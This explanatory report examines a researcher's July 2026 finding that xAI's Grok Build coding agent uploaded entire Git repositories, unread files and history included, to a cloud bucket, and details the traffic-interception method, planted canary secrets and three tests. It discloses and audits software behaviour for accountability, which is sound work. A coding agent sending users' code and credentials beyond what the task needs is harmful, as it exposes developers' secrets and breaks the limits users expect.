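# Cereblab's July 2026 finding that Grok Build uploaded whole Git repositories

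## Grok Build, Git repositories and how the traffic was recorded

Grok Build is xAI's coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on a programmer's own computer with the help of a language model on xAI's servers. In July 2026 a researcher who publishes as Cereblab recorded the network traffic of version 0.2.93 and found it copying whole Git repositories, old versions of files included, to xAI's cloud storage. The copying went on even when the researcher had told the agent to open no file. Cereblab (2026), in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, set out the evidence along with the commands for repeating it. (CLI stands for command-line interface.)

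### What a coding agent has to send

A programmer gives a coding agent a request, such as "find out why the login page fails". A program on the programmer's computer sends the model the request, typically with standing instructions and a few facts about the project. The model may reply with an action for the program to take, such as opening a file, searching for a word, changing a line or running the tests. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished. A command-line agent does all this in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026), the company's announcement of the source release in mid-July, lists all these parts, including code that assembles the context, code that interprets the model's responses, and tools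 for reading, editing and searching files and for running commands.

Models of this size don't fit on an ordinary laptop, so they run on the provider's machines, and anything the model reads, such as a function it is asked to repair, has to be sent there. Gergely writes in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, that every tool of this kind sends its context window (the text the model is working from at that moment) to the server that runs the model. Cereblab also concedes this. The exception is an agent whose model runs on the user's own hardware, which xAI advertised as an option for Grok Build only after the July disclosure.

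A recording that only showed code leaving the computer would therefore not have been news. But the model does not need files it never reads, and Gergely distinguishes sending an entire codebase from sending context. To show that Grok Build had done something unusual, Cereblab had to establish which files left the computer and by what route.

### Grok Build from May to December 2026

xAI launched the tool on 14 May 2026. It was the company's first coding agent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026), and a late entry in a market where Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already had users. At first few people could try it. xAI restricted the early beta to subscribers of SuperGrok Heavy, its most expensive plan, at $300 a month, as Engadget's *xAI introduces its coding agent called Grok Build* reported. In the Hacker News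 discussion that meetpateltech (2026) opened under the title *Grok Build*, one commenter had seen an introductory offer of $99 a month for six months, and several others gave the price as their reason for staying away.

On 25 May xAI opened the beta to everyone on its cheaper paid plans, SuperGrok and X Premium+, according to a post reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *xAI launches an early beta of Grok Build* (2026). A new model, Grok 4.5, followed on 8 July. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), it became the default in Grok Build and was free to use there for a limited time, though not yet in the European Union. Gergely's account says that the model came close to the leading coding models at 60 to 70 percent lower cost, and that many developers used it through Grok Build because that was easiest. It is unclear how many did, since the company's announcement contains no user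 figures. Within days of the release, people were using for free a tool that had cost $300 a month in May, and Cereblab did part of the testing on that free allowance.

The July coverage uses "xAI", "SpaceXAI" and "SpaceX" for the same developer. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and on 6 July, only days before the disclosure, the company announced on X that it was now SpaceXAI (Gizmodo, 2026). On 4 October, Musk posted that the unit would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump's push for the term "super intelligence"; the date comes from Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The company is called xAI below, except in quotations and titles.

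The meaning of "Grok Build" has also changed. Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in AI agent, belonged to a separate company that began working with xAI in April. SpaceX finished buying that company in August, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). The editor was renamed Grok Build on 30 November, as *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the same day. The terminal tool remains as the editor's companion, but *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it now runs on Cursor's agent harness, the software layer that connects a model to files and commands. Cereblab recorded the terminal tool as it was in July, so its recordings are not evidence about the editor, and new recordings would be needed to find out what the December terminal tool sends.

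### What a Git repository contains

Git is the program most software developers use to track changes to their files. A project folder that Git tracks is called a repository. Each time a developer saves a version, Git stores a commit, which is a snapshot of the project with a date, an author and a short message. The commits make up the project's history and are stored in a hidden subfolder. They let a team return to any earlier version, so Git keeps old content even after someone deletes it from the current files.

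Suppose a programmer writes a settings file, `config.py`, with a database password in it, and commits it. The next day she notices the mistake, removes the line and commits again. Anyone who opens the folder now sees no password. Two commands bring it back:

```
$ git log --oneline
b71e0c4 Remove password
3fa92d1 Add database settings

$ git show 3fa92d1:config.py
DB_PASSWORD = "tulip-42"
```

The first command lists the commits, and the second prints the file from the older one. Anyone with a copy of the history can run them. To remove the password, she would have to rewrite the history in every copy of the repository, so the usual advice is to change the password itself. Because the history keeps old versions of files, uploading a repository with its history can expose more than uploading only the files its owner sees in the folder.

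Git records only the files that a developer has told it to record, which are called tracked files. Any other file in the folder is untracked. An untracked file is also ignored if its name matches a pattern in a list, usually kept in a file called `.gitignore`. Git then skips the file and no longer lists it as untracked. Adding a name to the list has no effect on a file that Git already tracks.

The distinction matters most for the `.env` file, a plain text file of settings that a program loads when it starts, with one `NAME=value` pair per line. Developers keep passwords and access keys in it to keep them out of the code. They conventionally put `.env` on the ignore list from the beginning, but nothing enforces this, and many repositories contain one that somebody committed by accident.

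Git can also pack a repository into a single file, called a Git bundle. Anyone who has the bundle can run `git clone` on it to recover the tracked files and their history. A bundle contains only committed material, so it leaves out untracked files, ignored files and uncommitted edits. A captured bundle is therefore very strong evidence about tracked files, but it is no evidence that an ignored `.env` file left the machine.

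The uploads went to a Google Cloud Storage bucket named `grok-code-session-traces`. A bucket is a container that a customer rents from a cloud storage service to hold files. Google supplies the disks, and the customer decides who may open the bucket.

### Who Cereblab is

Little is known about who Cereblab is. The analysis appeared on GitHub, a code-sharing site, under the handle @cereblab, with the self-description "Independent AI Safety Checker". It gives no real name, employer or qualifications, and switches between "I" and "we". Two of the tested repositories are named `cereblab_api` and `cereblab_auth`, and Cereblab describes them as real code. This suggests someone who builds software and used their own projects, but that is a guess based on the names.

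Because Cereblab is a pseudonym, readers cannot rely on the author's reputation and need evidence they can check themselves. Cereblab published a list of the captured files with their fingerprints, the search commands that produce each count, and a section on what the tests did not prove. Cereblab also admits two mistakes, both relevant to the choice of method.

Cereblab first used `nettop`, a Mac utility that shows how many bytes each running program sends. It showed less than a megabyte for Grok Build, and Cereblab wrongly concluded that the large uploads were failing and that the program then deleted the files locally. A separate process handled the uploads, so `nettop` did not count their traffic under the process Cereblab was watching, and some data could go straight to Google's addresses without passing through xAI's server. In an early draft, Cereblab then made the opposite error.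 Grok Build places files for upload in a folder, `~/.grok/upload_queue`, and Cereblab took the emptying of that folder as a sign that the files had been sent. But the program also empties the folder when it gives up on an upload. Cereblab withdrew both inferences and recorded the requests themselves instead.

### Recording the traffic

Cereblab installed grok 0.2.93 on a Mac with an Apple processor, using xAI's published install command, and logged in through the browser with an ordinary consumer account. The recordings do not cover programmers who connect to xAI's models with an API key, or companies whose contracts set stricter terms on data.

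Grok Build encrypts its traffic, so simply intercepting it would have yielded only scrambled bytes and their destinations. Cereblab therefore used a free program called mitmproxy. When a program opens an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate, and the program accepts it if an authority on the computer's trusted list has signed it. Mitmproxy creates its own authority. Cereblab added that authority to the Mac's trusted list and set Grok Build's environment so that its requests went first to mitmproxy, on the same machine. For each connection, mitmproxy presented a certificate it had signed itself, decrypted the request, recorded it, and passed it on to the real server over a second encrypted connection.

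Some programs prevent this with certificate pinning, which means they accept only one particular certificate, whatever the computer's list contains. Grok Build did not pin its certificates, so the recording worked. The method requires control of the computer, so its success doesn't mean an outsider could have read the uploads on their way to xAI.

An add-on script logged the type, server, path, size in bytes and returned status code of every request. For requests to xAI's servers, it also saved the full content. The script would have missed any traffic that ignored the proxy setting, so the byte counts are a minimum. During some runs, Cereblab also copied files from the upload folder before Grok Build could remove them, then unpacked the copies. Only a recorded request can confirm that Grok Build sent something, because the copied files just show what it had prepared to send.

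The log contained two streams that matter here, and most of the argument depends on keeping them apart:

- **The model channel** consists of requests to `/v1/responses`. They carry the conversation, including the text of any file the agent has read, to the model. Without them the agent could not work.
- **The storage channel** consists of requests to `/v1/storage`. They carry compressed archives of the session and copies of the repository. The cycle of request, reply and action does not depend on them.

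Requests of both kinds went to the same xAI server, `cli-chat-proxy.grok.com`. The link from the storage channel to the Google bucket comes partly from the program file, in which Cereblab found the bucket's name and the message "Uploading bytes to GCS via proxy", where GCS is Google Cloud Storage. Text inside a program shows that the code for an upload exists. Whether the code ran is a question for the traffic log. (The log also showed usage statistics going to Mixpanel, an analytics company, which is common practice and a separate matter.)

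Cereblab planted unique strings, called canaries, so that it could trace captured data back to particular files. One throwaway repository had a different canary in each file, and its secrets file held a fake API key and a fake database password that both began with `CANARY7F3A9`. If a canary appears in a captured request, the content of that file has left the machine. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the file stayed put, because a text search can miss a canary inside a compressed archive until someone unpacks it. Some prompts had the agent read files, while others told it to answer "OK" and open nothing. Grok Build has a mode for scripted runs like these, `-p`, which takes a single prompt from the command line and needs no one at the screen. The Decoder mentioned this mode in its launch coverage.

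### Status codes and the program's fingerprint

The log's status codes matter as much as its byte counts, because a program can try to send a file and fail. A web server answers each request with a three-digit status code, such as 404 if nothing exists at the address, 429 if the sender has made too many requests, or 200 if the request succeeded. A large request followed by a 200 means that the data went out and the server accepted it. It doesn't show how long xAI kept the data or what the company did with it, and Cereblab states that the recordings don't show xAI training models on anyone's code.

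Cereblab also published the program file's SHA-256 fingerprint, a string of 64 characters calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one byte of the file produces a completely different string. Anyone who downloads grok 0.2.93 and gets the same string, which begins `2a97ba67`, can be sure they are testing the same program as Cereblab and not a version that xAI had quietly altered. On 13 July, the user wetlink reported an identical fingerprint on a second Mac in a comment under the analysis.

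The same program file can behave differently at different times, because Grok Build fetches settings from xAI's servers and some of these server flags turn uploading on or off. The flag for uploads was off by 13 July, when wetlink checked. Anyone who repeats the test with the same file after that date may see no upload, which would not contradict the earlier recordings.

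## The first test: a file of planted passwords

Cereblab's first finding concerns files that Grok Build opens while it works. The throwaway repository with the canaries held source code, a README, a JavaScript file in a subfolder and the secrets file, which had two lines:

```
API_KEY=CANARY7F3A9-SECRET-should-not-leave
DB_PASSWORD=CANARY7F3A9-DBPASS
```

In a real project, the first line would hold the key a program uses to identify itself to an outside service, and the second would hold the password to the program's database. Anyone who obtained both could run up charges on the owner's account and read the customers' records.

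Cereblab ran Grok Build on this folder while recording its traffic with mitmproxy. The write-up doesn't give the prompt, but the commands for repeating the run use "read every file". If the original prompt was similar, the agent opened the secrets file because the researcher had asked it to read every file, and the test can't show whether it would have opened that file unasked. Cereblab writes that Grok "reads liberally", opening any file relevant to the task, but describes no run in which the agent chose to open a secrets file on its own.

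Grok Build would have opened a `.env` file without asking the user, unless the user had written a rule against it. Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that tracks changes to xAI's documentation, has a copy of the company's guide for business customers from 28 June, about two weeks before the disclosure. The guide lists the operations that Grok Build approves without asking, whatever permission mode is on. These include reading a file and running the command `cat`, which prints a file's contents. Users could write rules to forbid particular actions, and the program checked those rules first.

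### The copy in the model channel

The first copy of the secrets was in a request to `/v1/responses`. The decrypted body was 48,070 bytes and contained a list of messages and the model name `grok-4.5`, so the request was a turn in the conversation with the model. Cereblab searched the saved body with the text-search command `grep` and found both lines of the secrets file word for word. The recorded requests also contained the canaries from the other files.

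Grok Build had therefore sent the password out. It is less certain that the server accepted this request, because the saved file contains the request body but no status code. Cereblab points this out and claims only that this copy was sent. The missing status code matters little, since the body had already left the computer by the time the server replied.

### The copy in the session archive

The second copy was in a compressed archive of about 16 KB. Cereblab copied it from Grok Build's upload folder and unpacked it with a command of this form:

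```
gzip -dc session_state.tar.gz | tar -xO | grep -a CANARY
```

The first part decompresses the archive, the second prints the contents of its files, and the third picks out the lines that contain a canary. The output included the fake key, the fake password and the markers from the other files.

The archive was copied from the researcher's own disk, so it shows only that Grok Build had packed the secrets for upload. As evidence of the upload, Cereblab relies on the log of another run, with a 12 GB repository, in which xAI's server accepted every storage request. The archive was probably uploaded the same way, but Cereblab published no recorded storage request that contains the planted password. The Hacker News, a security news site, first describes the archive as "bound for storage", which fits the evidence. A few sentences later it describes the credential file as "stored", which the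 evidence doesn't prove.

xAI's own code makes the upload more plausible. The text inside version 0.2.93 includes the path of a source file, `upload/trace.rs`. After xAI published the source code in mid-July, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found a function in `upload/trace.rs` called `upload_session_state`. By then it did nothing except return an error to the effect that the upload was unavailable. The name suggests that xAI had written a function for sending session archives, though it can't confirm any particular upload.

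The second copy matters because the agent had no use for it. A model needs a file's text to answer a question about it, but the server could discard that text after sending the answer, whereas an archive is meant to keep it. As long as the archive exists and a password in it still works, any employee or intruder who can open the bucket could use that password. Developers might therefore have to replace any real credentials in their repositories, as Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported.

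xAI may also keep what arrives on the model channel, so the contrast between the two channels is not absolute. *Security*, an FAQ page under the company's newer name, SpaceXSI, last updated in October 2026, states that the company stores all API requests and responses for 30 days by default, in case of suspected abuse. That rule is for customers who connect with an API key, and Cereblab used a consumer login. But xAI's June guide limits its promise that no prompts or code will remain after a session to organizations with zero data retention (an arrangement under which the provider keeps no customer data after processing it). An ordinary user could not assume from either document that the first copy would be deleted after the reply. The archive was an additional copy, stored elsewhere, and neither document gives a time limit for it.

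### The control run

Because the researcher had told the agent to read the secrets, Cereblab did another run with the prompt "Reply exactly OK, do not read any files". The folder contained a file named `untouched_secret.txt` with its own marker, and a search of the recorded requests did not find that marker.

So Grok Build does not put the whole folder's contents into the conversation at the start. In the earlier run, the secrets reached the model because the agent opened the file.

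The result does not extend to the storage channel, where Grok Build sends compressed copies of the repository. Cereblab could not decompress that data to look for this file, and it does not report unpacking a session archive from the control run. The archive from the secrets run can't show whether unread files are uploaded through this channel, because the agent had read all the marked files by then, and their text could have come from either the conversation or the folder itself.

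Cereblab therefore claims only that Grok Build did not upload the unread file through the model channel. This limit was necessary because, in other runs, Grok Build uploaded whole repositories, including unread files, through the storage channel.

### How much of this is normal

Cereblab concedes that cloud agents have to send the files they read, and The Hacker News also treats the traffic on the model channel as expected. If a programmer asks why a program can't reach its database, the agent may well open the settings file, and its contents, including the password, will go to the provider. On this view, whoever left a working password where an agent could read it is at fault.

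That is a little unfair to the programmer, because xAI advises customers in its own FAQ to keep API keys in environment variables (settings passed to a program when it starts) or in a tool made for storing secrets. A `.env` file is a common way to set environment variables, so many people who followed the advice would have had one in the project folder.

Cereblab makes the narrower complaint that Grok Build did not redact the secrets, that it packed them for storage, and that xAI did not mention the storage in the setup materials. Some of these points are stronger than others.

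Redacting a secret means replacing it with a placeholder before the text leaves the computer. The model seldom needs the actual value. To work out why a connection fails, it usually needs only the name `DB_PASSWORD` and the places where the code uses it. But if the agent rewrites the settings file with a placeholder in it, the real password is lost unless the program keeps a record of which placeholder stands for which secret and puts the value back. A filter that is too broad will also remove harmless text and mislead the model.

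The test does not show that other agents redact passwords, either. According to The Hacker News, Claude Code and Codex also send the files they open, so most of these tools may send `.env` files unredacted. It is reasonable to want that fixed, but Grok Build sending the file is weak evidence that xAI did anything unusual.

Storing the session is a stronger reason for complaint, because an agent can answer a prompt without leaving an archive in a bucket. The archive could have an innocent purpose. In the June guide preserved by Tech Dev Notes, xAI says users can synchronize and share sessions through a server named `code.grok.com`, and tells administrators that sessions "stay local-only" if they block it. However, the storage requests went to `cli-chat-proxy.grok.com`, which xAI listed as required because it also carries the traffic to the model. Blocking `code.grok.com` would therefore not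 have closed the route that Cereblab recorded.

Cereblab found no description of the session upload in the install script or the quickstart guide, although the upload was on by default. Cereblab acknowledges that it did not search all of xAI's documentation. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the documentation, lists 11 pages on Grok Build that xAI added on 4 July alone, including one about sessions.

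The June guide for businesses doesn't mention the upload, though an administrator would expect to find it there. xAI divides a session into six phases, from the user's input to the end of the session, and the only stored record it mentions is the history on the user's machine. It lists `storage.googleapis.com`, the address of Google's storage service, only as a fallback source for downloading the program.

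One document did refer to the upload. In a comment under Cereblab's analysis, the user wetlink reported that the configuration guide supplied with Grok Build lists the settings that turn session traces off, including one named `trace_upload`. Someone who read that guide closely could have learned that Grok Build had a trace upload and disabled it. Wetlink did not say whether the guide explained that a trace could contain the text of a `.env` file. According to Tech Dev Notes, xAI added a section on Grok Build to its security FAQ only on 28 July, after the disclosure. Cereblab's claim about the setup materials therefore holds, and the June guide extends it somewhat, but calling the upload undocumented would be too strong.

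### Ignored files and real keys

Git was tracking the secrets file in Cereblab's runs, although `.env` files are more often ignored. Cereblab did not test how Grok Build treats ignored files and makes no claim about it. The result might be the same, because an agent reads files from the disk, where an ignored file looks like any other. It might differ if Grok Build skips ignored files when it searches a project, as some tools do.

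The fake secrets also leave open a question about redaction. Some filters check the name in front of a value. *Redact client secrets and shell-stdin literal transcripts* (peyton-alt, 2026) proposed such a filter for a tool that stores agent session transcripts. The filter removes values whose names end in `_API_KEY`, `_TOKEN` or `_CLIENT_SECRET`. Other filters check the format of the value itself. Many services issue keys that begin with fixed letters, such as `sk-` or, in xAI's case, `xai-`, followed by a long random string. GitHub relies largely on such patterns when it scans code for leaked keys, and xAI takes part in that program, according to its FAQ.

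The test suggests that Grok Build doesn't redact secrets by variable name, at least for `API_KEY` and `DB_PASSWORD`, because it sent both lines in full. The test can't show whether Grok Build filters secrets by format, because the fake API key has no known prefix and ends in ordinary English words. A format filter could miss it but still catch a real key. Cereblab acknowledges this and claims only that Grok Build sent this particular file unredacted. Repeating the test with a real key, revoked beforehand, would show whether Grok Build filters real ones.

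## The second test: 5.10 GiB sent from a 12 GB repository

The control run did not establish what Grok Build sent through the storage channel. Cereblab could not search the compressed repository data for planted strings, so the second test measured how much data Grok Build sent. Cereblab filled repositories of different sizes with random data, ran Grok Build in each, and added up the bytes sent through each channel. If the program uploaded only what the model had read, a bigger repository would not by itself produce a bigger upload.

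Random data suits this test because compression can't shrink it. Compression saves space by replacing repeated patterns, which are common in source code. A 100 MB project might fit in a 20 MB archive, and you couldn't tell from the archive's size alone whether it held the whole project or a fifth of it. With random files, the size of the upload shows roughly how much of the repository it contains.

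### Four repository sizes

Cereblab started a fresh session for each repository and reports that the servers accepted every upload.

| Repository | What Grok Build sent | Log kept |
|---|---|---|
| 64 MB | One request of 50,548,145 bytes to xAI's server | No |
| About 600 MB | Dozens of requests of about 7.5 MB each to xAI's server | No |
| About 3 GB | Parts of 50 MB each, straight to Google's storage service | No |
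| About 12 GB | Requests of about 75 MB each to xAI's server, 73 of them before the recording stopped | Yes |

The write-up says Grok Build changes its upload method as the repository grows. It doesn't explain why the 3 GB repository went directly to Google while the 12 GB one went through xAI's server again.

In the first row, Cereblab gives the upload as 48 MB, a quarter less than the repository, although the files were supposed to be incompressible. Random data written as ordinary text characters (in base64, for example) shrinks by about a quarter when compressed, so the files may have contained data in this form. If the 12 GB repository did too, a complete upload would have been about 9 GB.

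Only the last log survives, because the sweep overwrote the log that held the 3 GB transfers and Cereblab did not save the two smaller ones. The published file `gcs_puts.txt`, meant for the direct transfers to Google, contains only a note that they are missing. At first the free account's quota prevented a repeat. Cereblab later upgraded the account, which lifted the quota, but reports no new recording at 3 GB. By 13 July a repeat was no longer possible because xAI had switched the uploads off.

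Although the only surviving log is for the largest of the four sizes, one log can't show a trend. The claim that the upload grows with the repository therefore depends on Cereblab's own account of the other three.

### The 12 GB log

The log, `wire_12gb.log`, lists 83 requests on the storage channel, and xAI's server answered all of them with status 200. One was a check, `batch_exists`, which programs of this kind use to ask whether the server already holds a piece of data. The other 82 carried content. Of these, 73 were almost identical in size, between 75,014,811 and 75,014,871 bytes. This command counts them:

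```
$ grep req=75014 wire_12gb.log | grep -c '> 200'
73
```

The first half selects the requests whose size begins with 75014, and the second half counts those that the server accepted. The 73 requests totaled 5,476,083,317 bytes, which is 5.48 GB (1 GB is a billion bytes) or 5.10 GiB (1 GiB is 1,073,741,824 bytes). The nine smaller uploads and the check added 144,688 bytes. Cereblab stopped the run while data was still being sent, and the last line of the log is another accepted upload of about 75 MB.

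The model channel carried 196,705 bytes in the same session, in five requests of up to 60,394 bytes each. The server refused four of them, one with a 402 (payment required) and three with a 429 (too many requests). Grok Build then printed a message that the free usage limit had been reached. The only other error in the log was a 404 for a session-tracking request.

The uploads continued after the server began rejecting model requests with 429 errors. Of the 83 storage requests, 76 appear in the log at or after the first 429. Only seven came earlier, so at least 66 of the large uploads, totaling nearly 5 GB, finished after that point. The upload therefore wasn't helping the model with its next reply. The write-up's heading calls the model quota the "only ceiling" on the upload. This is misleading because the quota stopped the conversation but not the upload, which continued until Cereblab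 ended the run.

### The ratio of 27,800

Cereblab divided the traffic on the storage channel by the traffic on the model channel and got a ratio of about 27,800. Axios gives "about 26,000" for the same session. The difference comes from the units:

```
5,476,083,317 bytes ÷ 196,705 bytes = 27,839
5,100,000,000 bytes ÷ 192,000 bytes = 26,563
```

The first line uses the byte counts from the log. The second divides the rounded figures, 5.1 gigabytes and 192 kilobytes, as if they were in decimal units. Cereblab had calculated both in binary units, where a kilobyte is 1,024 bytes and a gigabyte is 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 bytes. Reading them as decimal reduces the gigabyte figure by a factor of 1.024 three times and the kilobyte figure only once, so the ratio is almost 5 percent too low. Axios then seems to have rounded 26,563 down.

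A more serious problem is that nobody can say what the task was or how much data it needed, because the session was interactive and Cereblab did not log the prompt. The smaller number, 196,705 bytes, is the amount Grok Build sent to the model before and during the quota refusals, including four requests that the server turned away. Axios describes these 192 kilobytes as what the coding task required, and TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* says much the same of its ratio of 27,800.

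The ratio would also vary between uses of Grok Build, because storage traffic depends mostly on the size of the repository, and model traffic depends on how long the user works and what the agent reads. With the same 196,705 bytes of model traffic, the upload from the 64 MB repository would give a ratio of 257, and a complete upload of 12 GB would give about 61,000. A long working session would lower the ratio, because the agent resends the growing conversation with each request.

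For a small project, the ratio can fall below one even when the whole repository is uploaded. In the third test, Grok Build uploaded an entire repository in a single request of 152,102 bytes, which is less than the model traffic of the 12 GB session. The upload included a file that Cereblab had told the agent not to open.

The 12 GB repository was also deliberately extreme, because it held only random files that no programming task could need. A developer working on a real project of that size would need some of the files, so the model traffic would be larger. The 27,800 figure is therefore good evidence that the two channels carried different things, but weak evidence of how much unnecessary data a typical user sent.

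### What the volume proves

The log proves that several gigabytes left the computer and that the model never received them. The model requests totaled 196,705 bytes, only 0.004 percent of what went out on the storage channel. Even if they had contained nothing but text from the repository, random data can't be compressed to that size. Cereblab uses this argument to answer the objection about the missing prompt, because the agent cannot have read the repository into the conversation, whatever the user typed.

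That is right about the model, but not necessarily about the program on the user's computer. An agent can run a command that goes through every file in a folder and returns one line, such as a total size, and the model then sees only that line. Without the prompt, the log isn't enough to rule out that the session included such a command, or that the command was connected to the upload. This explanation is unlikely because the server accepted only one model request, but excluding it requires a run with a known prompt that forbids opening files, which the third test provides.

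The volume also doesn't show which files Grok Build uploaded. Cereblab did not unpack the large uploads, so the test can't show whether they included every tracked file, any ignored files, or the Git history.

The 5.10 GiB may not all have been distinct data from the 12 GB repository. According to the write-up, Grok Build places a snapshot of about 3 GB in its upload folder at every turn of the conversation. Under load the folder can grow to tens of gigabytes and fill the disk, which Cereblab reports as a separate bug. Grok Build might therefore have sent some files more than once, although the `batch_exists` check suggests that xAI tried to avoid this. Some of the data might also have been left over from the 3 GB repository, because Cereblab mentions starting fresh sessions but not emptying the folder between them. In either case, the upload would represent a smaller share of the 12 GB repository,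 but gigabytes of files that the model had not read would still have left the machine.

The recorded uploads amount to a little under half of the 12 GB, and nobody knows whether the rest would have followed. In a later run, xAI's server sent Grok Build a `max_upload_file_bytes` setting of 1 GiB, which Cereblab interprets as a limit on each file. The setting can't have been a limit on the whole session, because the 12 GB session had uploaded more than five times that much. There may have been another, higher limit, and Cereblab claims only that at least 5.1 GiB was uploaded.

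### The earlier conclusion that large uploads failed

The low `nettop` reading initially led Cereblab to believe that uploads of this size failed. If that had been true, the program would have done little more than waste disk space.

The reading itself may well have been correct. A short conversation with the model produces roughly a few hundred kilobytes, and `nettop` was not counting the separate process that did the uploading.

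Watching xAI's server instead of a process would also have missed data, because some of the large transfers go to Google. The program first requests permission from xAI's server to upload. The server returns a presigned address, a temporary web address at Google with the permission built into it, and the program sends the file there. In the sweep, Cereblab saw this at 3 GB, when a request to `/v1/storage/multipart/init` at xAI was followed by the 50 MB parts going to Google.

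Mitmproxy had neither blind spot, as long as a process used the proxy setting. The mistake is a warning to anyone checking a coding agent with an ordinary network monitor, because a low traffic figure for one process is very weak evidence that the agent sent nothing else.

### Evidence for the Google bucket

The bucket's name does not appear in the surviving log. All 73 large uploads went to xAI's server, and the researcher could not see what the server did with them afterwards. Other evidence supports the claim that they ended up in `grok-code-session-traces` on Google Cloud Storage.

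Part of the evidence that xAI used Google's storage service is text Cereblab found inside the program, including the bucket's name, the message about uploading to Google "via proxy", Google's storage address, and the paths of source files such as `xai-data-collector/src/gcs.rs`. The message fits the 12 GB session, in which xAI's server would have been the proxy that passed the data on. But the program also contains Amazon's library for S3, a rival storage service, so the presence of upload code doesn't settle which service xAI used. The bucket name is stronger evidence, because the only bucket Cereblab reports finding by name is Google's.

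A file named `metadata.json` is better evidence. Cereblab copied it from the upload folder during a run on `cereblab_api`, a real project of 298 files. It assigns each file a destination that begins like this:

```
gs://grok-code-session-traces/repo_changes_dedup/v2/
```

The prefix `gs://` marks an address on Google Cloud Storage. The last part of each address is a SHA-256 fingerprint of the file's contents, so identical files get the same address and the server needs to store only one copy. Here Grok Build had named the bucket as the destination for particular files from a particular project, which no one could tell from text inside the program.

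The file still records a plan. According to Cereblab, the quota stopped that run before the contents of the files went out. This seems slightly inconsistent with the 12 GB session, where uploads continued after the quota ran out, and the write-up doesn't explain the difference. Grok Build may start uploading only after the server has accepted at least one request to the model, as it had in the 12 GB session.

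Cereblab lost its recordings of the direct transfers at 3 GB. They would have been the best evidence, because Grok Build sent that data to an address containing the bucket's name, and Google's server accepted it. The surviving evidence shows that xAI's server accepted the data and that the program named the Google bucket as the destination, but no surviving request shows data arriving there.

The source code that xAI published in mid-July is consistent with these uploads. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, found that it still contained `upload/gcs.rs`, with code for sending files to a Google Cloud Storage bucket that he doesn't name, though xAI seemed to have disabled the uploads by then.

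## The third test: an unread file recovered, with the training opt-out on

Cereblab had not logged the prompt in the 12 GB session, and nobody had unpacked the uploads to see which files they contained. For the third test, Cereblab used a small real project, a prompt that forbade opening files, and an upload that fitted in a single request.

### The run and its repeat

Cereblab ran the test on `cereblab_api` after upgrading from the free account to SuperGrok. The project included a planted file, `src/_probe/never_read_canary.txt`, that contained the string `CANARY-XR47P2-NEVERREAD-UNIQUE`. The prompt was "Reply with exactly: OK. Do not read or open any files." A model can answer that without seeing any of the project.

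During the run, Grok Build sent a request of 152,102 bytes to `/v1/storage`, and xAI's server answered with status 200. The body of the request was a Git bundle. Cereblab saved it as `uploaded_repo.bundle` and ran `git clone` on it. Anyone with the file could do the same:

```
$ git clone uploaded_repo.bundle recovered
$ cat recovered/src/_probe/never_read_canary.txt
CANARY-XR47P2-NEVERREAD-UNIQUE
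```

The rebuilt repository had 47 files and 4 commits, and the planted file contained its marker word for word.

Cloning the bundle got around the compression that had limited the control run, and it also tested whether the capture was complete. Git identifies each stored file and commit by a hash of its contents, and it reports an error if any are missing or damaged. This bundle cloned successfully, so Cereblab didn't need a marker in each of the other 46 files.

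The result holds even if the agent disobeyed and opened the planted file, because opening a file only adds its text to the conversation and doesn't produce a bundle of the whole project and its past versions. Cereblab doesn't report searching this run's model channel for the marker, so the agent could in principle have opened the file.

Cereblab then repeated the run on `cereblab_auth`, an unrelated project written for Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small programs on Cloudflare's machines. The server accepted a 31,743-byte upload with an HTTP 200 response. Cloning the uploaded bundle recovered this project's marker, `CANARY-AUTH-4T8K2-NEVERREAD`, again from a file the agent had not read. Cereblab doesn't say how many files or commits the bundle contained. The second run makes it unlikely that the upload was caused by something specific to the first project. It is weaker evidence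 about other users, because the same researcher did both runs with the same version of the program.

### From a list of files to their contents

Before the upgrade, Cereblab had only a manifest listing the planted file and 30 of the project's own source files. Grok Build had put the manifest in its upload folder during the run that the quota stopped, on what Cereblab describes as a 298-file codebase.

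This showed that Grok Build had selected an unread file for upload but did not send its contents. A list of names and fingerprints reveals something about a project, but nobody can recover a file's text from its fingerprint. The bundle from the later run contained the text itself.

Cereblab doesn't explain why the project had 298 files in the first run and the bundle had only 47. The larger number may include files that Git wasn't tracking, such as installed libraries, or the project may have changed in between.

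This test also resolves both uncertainties in the volume test. The prompt is known and asked for one word, so the upload can't have been part of a task that went through every file. Anyone can also open the bundle to see which files it contains.

The large run still matters because 152 KB is no evidence about big repositories. Cereblab treats the 12 GB upload as the same mechanism on a larger scale, which is likely, but nobody has rebuilt a repository from its 73 requests. The program file also contains the name `after_codebase.tar.gz`, which indicates an ordinary compressed archive rather than a Git bundle, so Grok Build may have had more than one way of packing a project.

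### Secrets deleted from the current files

The four commits in the bundle matter because of what a history can hold. If the programmer in the `config.py` example had run Grok Build a month after removing her password, the bundle would have contained both commits. Someone who cloned it wouldn't even need to know which file to look in:

```
$ git log -p | grep DB_PASSWORD
-DB_PASSWORD = "tulip-42"
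+DB_PASSWORD = "tulip-42"
```

The command prints every change in the history and picks out the lines that mention the password. The minus sign marks the commit that removed the line, and the plus sign marks the older commit that added it.

Because the bundle contains the Git history, and Git history keeps committed files after they're deleted, a deleted secret would be uploaded too. Cereblab didn't test this by planting a secret and then deleting it. It also doesn't say whether Grok Build packed every branch (a separate line of development within a repository) or only one. If it packed only one, a password committed only on an abandoned branch might not have been uploaded.

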